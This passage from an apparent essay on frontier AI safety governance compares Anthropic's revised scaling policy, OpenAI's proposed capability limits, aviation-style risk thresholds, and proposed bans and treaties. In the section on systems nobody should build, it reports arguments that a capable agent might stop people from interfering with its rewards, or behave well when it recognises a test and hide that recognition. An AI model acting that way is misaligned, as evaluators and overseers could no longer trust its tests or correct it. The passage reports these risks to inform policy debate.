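Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made the commitment depend on them. The new rules apply to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic commits itself to delay in two situations:

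- If it has such a model, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

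If a competitor merely introduces a better safeguard that would be no harder for Anthropic to adopt, the company will try to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

The policy therefore does not commit Anthropic to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for. Anthropic argues that a developer that pauses alone lets those with the weakest protections set the pace, and loses the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls this a collective action problem, in which everyone might prefer a careful industry but no company wants to be careful alone.

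Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who questioned whether unilateral commitments make sense when competitors are "blazing ahead", and a board member who preferred flexible responses over tying the company "to the mast".

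The board member's image comes from the story of Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew the Sirens' song would tempt him to steer towards them. Competition is the strongest temptation an AI company faces, so a promise that lapses when competition becomes fierce lapses when people most need it. Press critics made a simpler complaint. Firstpost wrote that Anthropic had weakened one of its cornerstone safety pledges, and PC Gamer called the old promise the company's defining one.

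Anthropic's argument is still better than its critics allow, because a pause by the leader may save nobody if two careless companies are a month behind. But the argument works only if the competitors really are close and careless, and Anthropic itself judges whether they are. None of the leading companies has to stop if they all reason this way.

The new policy partly protects against this abuse. Anthropic must admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the danger from other developers' models. When the comparison with competitors is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic still measures absolute risk but no longer promises to act on the result regardless of what its competitors do. It had revised the policy four more times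 by July 2026, and the latest version still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

### Could common rules restore an absolute test?

A rule that binds every company would remove the main reason companies compare themselves with rivals. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before building a model beyond each limit. To pass the first, they would have to show they could reliably monitor what the model does. OpenAI cited the cost of its own pause in September as a reason for common standards.

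Altman and Brockman warned that even an AI designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. On this view, evidence that an AI is friendly would not be enough to justify building it.

The proposal needs a measure of ability that works for every company. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other tests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, and the company left open who would enforce the limits.

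California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Neither law requires a proof or sets a maximum probability of disaster. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a single process for meeting both laws' requirements. The process covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses only internally, if they might get around human oversight.

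Some officials want more. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until outsiders had approved its safeguards. He used the same metaphor as Anthropic's board member and told the court that the companies "have asked the government to tie them to the mast".

### Limits from aviation and nuclear power

Aviation has more exact rules. Clymer and colleagues reproduce an International Civil Aviation Organization table that combines five levels of likelihood with five levels of severity. The worse the accident, the less likely it has to be. Regulators generally want airliners designed so that the chance of a system failure causing a catastrophe is no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The American nuclear regulator uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

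Applying this principle to AI leads to very low limits on risk. Suppose a regulator accepts a 0.1% risk of an accident that would kill 10,000 people, which is an average of ten deaths. To keep the average at ten for an accident that would kill all eight billion people, the risk must be no more than about one in 800 million.

No developer could show that an AI's risk of causing extinction is as low as aviation's numbers require, because the chance of a mistake in the argument would alone be far greater. A proof of friendliness wouldn't meet that standard either, since the proved AI in the earlier example still had a risk of about one in 500.

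A less exact comparison still supports much stricter rules than today's. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. Governments require strict precautions in nuclear power and other fields against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. A reader who doubts the 10% can still accept the argument, because even a 0.1% chance of extinction would mean eight million expected deaths.

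Setting a numerical limit also requires deciding who must estimate the risk. Nobody knows how to calculate it reliably, so if a company must show that its risk is below 0.1%, it may have to delay its strongest models, whereas if a regulator must show that the risk is above 0.1%, nearly every model will pass.

### Systems that nobody should build yet

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including Bengio and Russell, argued in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) that no safety test would be good enough for some agents that learn by reinforcement to plan over long periods. A sufficiently capable agent of this kind could have reason to stop people from interfering with its rewards, and might do so if it had the chance.

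Testing would not settle whether an agent would behave well after release. An agent that recognises the test may behave well in order to be released, and a test that gives it a real opportunity to escape is itself dangerous. Cohen and colleagues concluded that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and should control the resources needed to build them.

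This is a strong objection to relying on tests of trustworthiness, but it does not show that such an agent would be unsafe. Better ways of examining an AI's reasoning might provide the missing evidence. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should already track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and stop when recognition passes a set level. That would help only if the model did not also learn to hide that recognition.

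The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 asks for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports the project. Tens of thousands of people signed it. It does not require proof or unanimous agreement, but it takes the decision away from the companies' managers, who would need to persuade scientists and the public.

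That consensus does not exist. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance that AI better than humans at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. A ban on these terms could last a very long time, particularly if scientists insist on evidence that only a superintelligence could provide. The signatories can reply that people who may die from a failed experiment are entitled to refuse it. Requiring public support makes sense for that reason, although such support is poor evidence that an AI is safe.

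Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, turned the demand into a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a group of countries in banning new training runs of more than 10^24 calculations and monitoring those above 10^22. People could keep using existing models. The limit is low, about a quarter of the calculations it took to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until people can build superintelligence safely, possibly for decades. In 2013, MIRI insisted that a friendly AI would definitely fail without a proof, but here its researchers ask for a solution to the alignment problem without requiring a proof.

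They agree with Anthropic that one careful party cannot do much alone. They estimate that an American pause might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Anthropic concluded that it should stay free to continue, while they want governments to stop everybody.

The table shows what each standard would allow if someone applied it at the end of 2026.

| Standard | What would justify going ahead | What it would permit now |
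|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | A published account of the risks and benefits; for highly capable models, a strong argument for safety if the company has a clear lead or its rivals can all make one | Opus 5.5, and more capable models if a careless rival is close |
| OpenAI's reviews | Senior managers' agreement that the protections are sufficient | Further training, which resumed in October, but not the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
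| A 0.1% limit on catastrophe, the example from Clymer and colleagues | An estimate of total risk below the limit | Weak models; the strongest only if regulators accept a very uncertain estimate |
| An extinction limit on the scale used in aviation | Evidence that the risk is around one in a billion | Only systems plainly too weak to threaten humanity |
| Cohen and colleagues' ban | Nothing, for sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods | Ordinary chatbots; regulators would have to decide whether the newest agents are already too capable |
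| The Statement on Superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus and strong public support | All present models, but no work to develop superintelligence |
| The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues | A solution to the main problems of alignment | Existing models and small training runs, but no new model on the scale of today's leaders |
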